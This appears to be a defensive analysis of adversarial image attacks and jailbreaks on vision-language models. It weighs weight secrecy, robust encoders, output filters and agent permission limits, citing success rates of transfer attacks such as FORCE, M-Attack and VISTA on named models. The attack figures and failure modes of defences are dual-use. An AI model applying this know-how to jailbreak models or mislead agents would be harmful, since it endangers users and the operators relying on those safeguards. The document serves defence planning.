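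The 5% case is closer to the weaker transferred image jailbreaks, such as FORCE on Claude Sonnet 4. Here the possibility of a leak nearly doubles the attack's expected success rate. Halving either the leak probability or the transfer rate would lower it to about 7.4%. Keeping the weights secret substantially reduces expected success in this case, so protecting them is a sensible defence.

It is uncertain which row describes jailbreaks on the newest models. If the 42% success rate that Zhang and colleagues measured on GPT-5.6 came entirely from the image, a 5% chance of a leak would raise expected success only to about 45%, and jailbreaks would closely resemble perception attacks. Until someone measures a baseline, the lower row may be the better guide. Small, chosen errors such as the intact phone screen may also belong in the lower row if they rarely transfer.

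Assuming that attacks always succeed after a leak is pessimistic, particularly for a model with a robust encoder. The calculation also ignores thieves who remove the model's refusals, so the 9.75% greatly understates the effect of a leak on misuse in general. The 5% chance of a leak also needs a time period. If it is annual, the chance of at least one leak in three years is about 14%, and a company that keeps the same encoder for that long is exposed throughout.

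### The case for spending little now

Criminals have easier options than optimized images, such as putting readable text in a picture, and there is no public case of a criminal using an optimized image against a commercial VLM. A robust encoder wouldn't stop a model from following instructions written in an image, except by making the model worse at reading. Spending on filters, permissions and account security would also reduce the attacks that already happen.

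Adopting a defence early can also be a mistake. A company that added FARE to its product would have lost much of the model's ability to read text, a loss that the encoder in *Double Visual Defense* largely avoided. Such a loss affects every user on every picture, while the defence helps only when someone attacks. If researchers keep reducing these losses, a company that waits a year could get a better defence that harms the model's performance less.

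Where keeping model weights secret still works, it makes waiting less dangerous. If an image jailbreak succeeds only a few percent of the time and the attacker may lose an account with each failed attempt, the developer can watch for improvement in the attacks and respond later. But perception attacks already make models misidentify the subject of a picture so often that secrecy gives the developer little extra time.

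### The case for spending early

Attacks can improve faster than a developer can react. In tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its successor, FOA-Attack, succeeded 20% of the time. VISTA reached 64% without querying Claude while building the images, and 70% when it could send 121 queries per image, at a cost of about $0.21. Claude's weights were secret in all four tests. A developer who had seen only the first result might have put off work on robustness for years.

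These rates use a lenient threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, which requires the description to match the target more closely, VISTA's success rate fell from 70% to 31%. With a budget of 8 instead of 16, it succeeded only 5% of the time on Claude but 82% on GPT-5. The attack is therefore still limited on some models, though similar limits on earlier attacks didn't last.

Replacing an encoder is slow. A company has to train it, train the connector and language model to use it, repeat the safety tests and move customers to the new model. Malik and colleagues failed to repair a VLM with a fragile encoder, which suggests there may be no quick patch. If the process takes a year and a practical attack spreads in three months, a company that starts only when the attack appears will be exposed for about nine months.

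Mistakes also do more harm when the model is an agent. When a VLM only describes pictures, a person can often notice a wrong answer, but an agent may pay for the cracked phone before anyone looks at the photograph. As agents get more permissions, the same attack success rate causes more damage, and attackers have more reason to learn the method.

Permission limits and honest testing are worth paying for now because they are cheap and also help against other attacks. Retrofitting a small robust encoder to a general-purpose product usually isn't worthwhile because it reduces ordinary accuracy too much. A developer that is about to train a new encoder anyway can include attacked pictures from the start, when the accuracy loss seems smallest. Otherwise, the developer will have a fragile component for several more years. The extra computing cost could still be large, so the developer should first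 run a trial on a smaller encoder.

### Where different organizations should start

| Organization | First priority | Next | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | Adaptive tests using its own weights | Robustness in the next encoder | A low success rate from one old transfer attack |
| Company fine-tuning an open model | Output filters and repeated safety tests | A robust encoder, if reading text matters little | Hiding which model it started from |
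| Agent operator | Permission limits and approval for costly actions | Extra checks on pictures that trigger those actions | JPEG compression or resizing |

A closed developer knows more about its system than outside attackers do, and should use that knowledge in testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving internal testers advantages over real attackers, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser thresholds, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. For optimized images, testers should be able to compute gradients through the cleaner, detector and model together. The developer should also run the best available transfer attacks on every new model. If white-box attacks succeed but transfer attacks fail, weight security deserves more of the budget. If both succeed, spending more on guarding the weights won't solve the problem.

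A company that fine-tunes an open model can't rely on secrecy to the same extent, because attackers may already have the encoder or something close to it. It should first check whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, as fine-tuning on ordinary data did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. An output filter can then catch some harmful answers, whatever caused them. FARE is designed to replace CLIP without retraining the rest of the model, so a company whose product uses CLIP can test it at little expense. It should compare both encoders on its own pictures, since performance on invoices or forms may drop much more than the average reported in a study.

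Agent operators often rent their model and can't change its encoder, but they still control the agent's tools, its spending limits and when a person has to approve an action. They can start by listing every action that a single misread image could trigger and the largest possible loss from each. A shopping agent might buy items under $20 without asking but show the buyer the seller's original photographs before spending $400 on a phone.
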